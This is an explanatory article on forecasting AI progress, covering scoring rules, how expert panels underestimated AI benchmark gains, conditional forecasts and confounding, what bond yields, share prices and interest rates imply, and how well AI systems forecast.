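Forecasters get their best expected score under this formula by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance and says so, the expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% would worsen the expected score to 0.25, the same as a forecast of 50%.

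One result can't show whether a forecaster is good, because events with a 30% chance often happen. Over many questions, events that a good forecaster puts at 70% should happen about 70% of the time. Easy questions also produce good scores, so RAND ranked its forecasters by how they did relative to others.

Forecasts can change without any news. In May 2025, the RAND crowd gave a 55% chance of new US export controls on AI chips, cloud access or model weights by the end of the year. By December it gave 10%. If a new rule was equally likely on any day and none had appeared, the chance would have fallen to about 7% by then because only three weeks were left. So the crowd may hardly have changed its view of the policy.

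### How forecasters have done on AI

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy* examines 38 of the tournament's questions that had answers by mid-2025. The experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated AI progress but overestimated progress in climate technology.

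The newer panel has made similar errors. In late 2025, its median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33% of them soon after the survey closed. The Institute concludes that the panel's median expert is probably substantially underestimating progress.

This benchmark exaggerates the change somewhat because it had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the best earlier models had solved one each. But those models had solved three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total solved by any AI.

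A larger test gave a similar result. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 about METR's 80% time horizon. The longest measured horizon was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Even if the horizon then doubled only every seven months, it would pass six hours by the end of 2026.

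These errors are a reason to expect AI capabilities to arrive earlier than the panel's median forecast. They are a weaker reason to raise its electricity forecast, because data centres and power lines take years to build however quickly models improve. The panel's 2030 forecasts will better test its judgement about inputs.

### Conditional forecasts and causes

A conditional forecast gives the probability or date of one event if another happens. The Institute's date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an example. The Institute defines AGI as an affordable system that beats the 90th-percentile professional at nearly all non-physical work. The forecast assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. On that assumption, the median expert expects the panel to agree by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

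But the median expert gives only an 80% chance that it happens before 2100. Multiplying by 0.8 gives about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so without the condition the median date would be in the late 2050s. This is approximate, because the two medians may come from different experts.

Metaculus asked when AI would be able to develop AI software, depending on whether the United States restricted compute before 2026. The 12 forecasters predicted July 2028 with a restriction and April 2027 without one. The government imposed no such restriction, so the July 2028 forecast cannot be checked, and Metaculus annulled it.

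The difference of 15 months is not necessarily the delay that a restriction would cause. An invented example about compute growth shows why. Suppose AI is equally likely to progress quickly or disappointingly, and investors are more likely to cut spending if it disappoints:

| | Fast progress | Disappointing progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that compute growth slows | 20% | 80% |
| Date of advanced AI if compute growth continues | 2029 | 2037 |
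| Date of advanced AI if compute growth slows | 2030 | 2038 |

Slower compute growth delays advanced AI by one year, whether progress is fast or disappointing. But if we learn only that compute growth has slowed, disappointing progress becomes four times as likely as fast progress, and the average arrival date is 2036.4. If compute growth continues, the average is 2030.6. The conditional forecasts differ by almost six years, although the slowdown causes only one year of delay.

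The bias can also go the other way. A government might restrict compute because AI is advancing alarmingly fast. Forecasters might then give an earlier date with the restriction than without it, even if they thought the restriction would slow AI.

A conditional forecast gives a better estimate of cause when its condition has little to do with AI progress. For example, an earthquake that damaged TSMC's factories would reduce the supply of chips whether or not AI had disappointed investors. Forecasters can also specify the level of AI capability in the question, for example by asking what would happen if compute growth halved in 2028 while time horizons were still on trend.

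### What market prices imply

Investors put far more money behind their views than forecasters on any platform do, and asset prices change every day. But a price reflects several things at once, so turning it into a probability requires assumptions.

The credit spread is the extra interest that a risky borrower pays compared with a government. Dividing it by the share of their money that lenders would lose in a default gives a rough yearly chance of default. CoreWeave's bonds yielded 15% in October 2026. If government bonds paid 5%, the spread would be 10 points, and if lenders expected to lose 60% in a default, the yearly chance would be 10 ÷ 60, or 17%. Over five years, that compounds to 60%. If three of the ten points compensated investors for bearing risk and for the difficulty of selling the bonds, the five-year chance would be 46%. The chips might also keep running after a default,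 because a new owner could take them over.

Share prices depend on how much companies will earn as well as whether AI spending continues. Suppose a chip company's shares would be worth $150 if the boom lasts and $50 if it ends. A price of $100 implies a 50% chance that it lasts. If the shares would be worth $200 in a lasting boom, the same price implies a 33% chance. Shares in one company can also fall because a competitor is doing better, even while the industry grows.

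Lennart Heim, who studies compute, claims in RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro* that he noticed its growing importance before Nvidia's share price reflected it. His account suggests that specialists can sometimes be ahead of the market, but we hear less often from those who were wrong.

Real interest rates, which exclude inflation, can indicate what investors expect for the whole economy. If people expect to be much richer soon, they have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them more. A standard formula is:

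real interest rate = impatience + aversion to uneven consumption × growth in consumption

With impatience at 1%, aversion at 1 and growth at 2%, the interest rate is 3%. GATE's default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 would imply a rate of 24%. No major government pays close to that on its bonds, so bond investors don't expect such growth.

Interest rates are much less useful for detecting a small chance of very fast growth. A 5% chance of 23% growth would raise expected growth from 2% to about 3%, and the interest rate by roughly one percentage point. Government deficits, central banks or heavy borrowing for data centres could raise rates by as much. People who expect AI to take their jobs might also save more, which would push rates down.

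### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems can answer thousands of forecasting questions and update their answers every day. That could help with narrow questions about chips or power that attract only ten forecasters on Metaculus.

By May 2026, the best AI system was approaching the accuracy of the Metaculus crowd but was still far behind professional forecasters, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Companies have released better models since then, so the gap may have narrowed. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, argues in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that superforecasters also lead on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of AI forecasters. The company has an interest in this conclusion, but it makes the fair point that only a fraction of the test's questions have answers so far, and most of those are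 short-term.

Timing can also make comparisons unfair. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) compares forecasts by three AI systems with those of experts and Metaculus users. One system, Mantic, produced its forecasts on 16 June, while the Metaculus figures are from 11 August, so Metaculus users had eight more weeks of news.

Another disadvantage of using AI to forecast chips, power and money in 2030 is that nobody has been able to test how well it forecasts four years ahead. The AI systems that can compete with a human crowd are much less than four years old.
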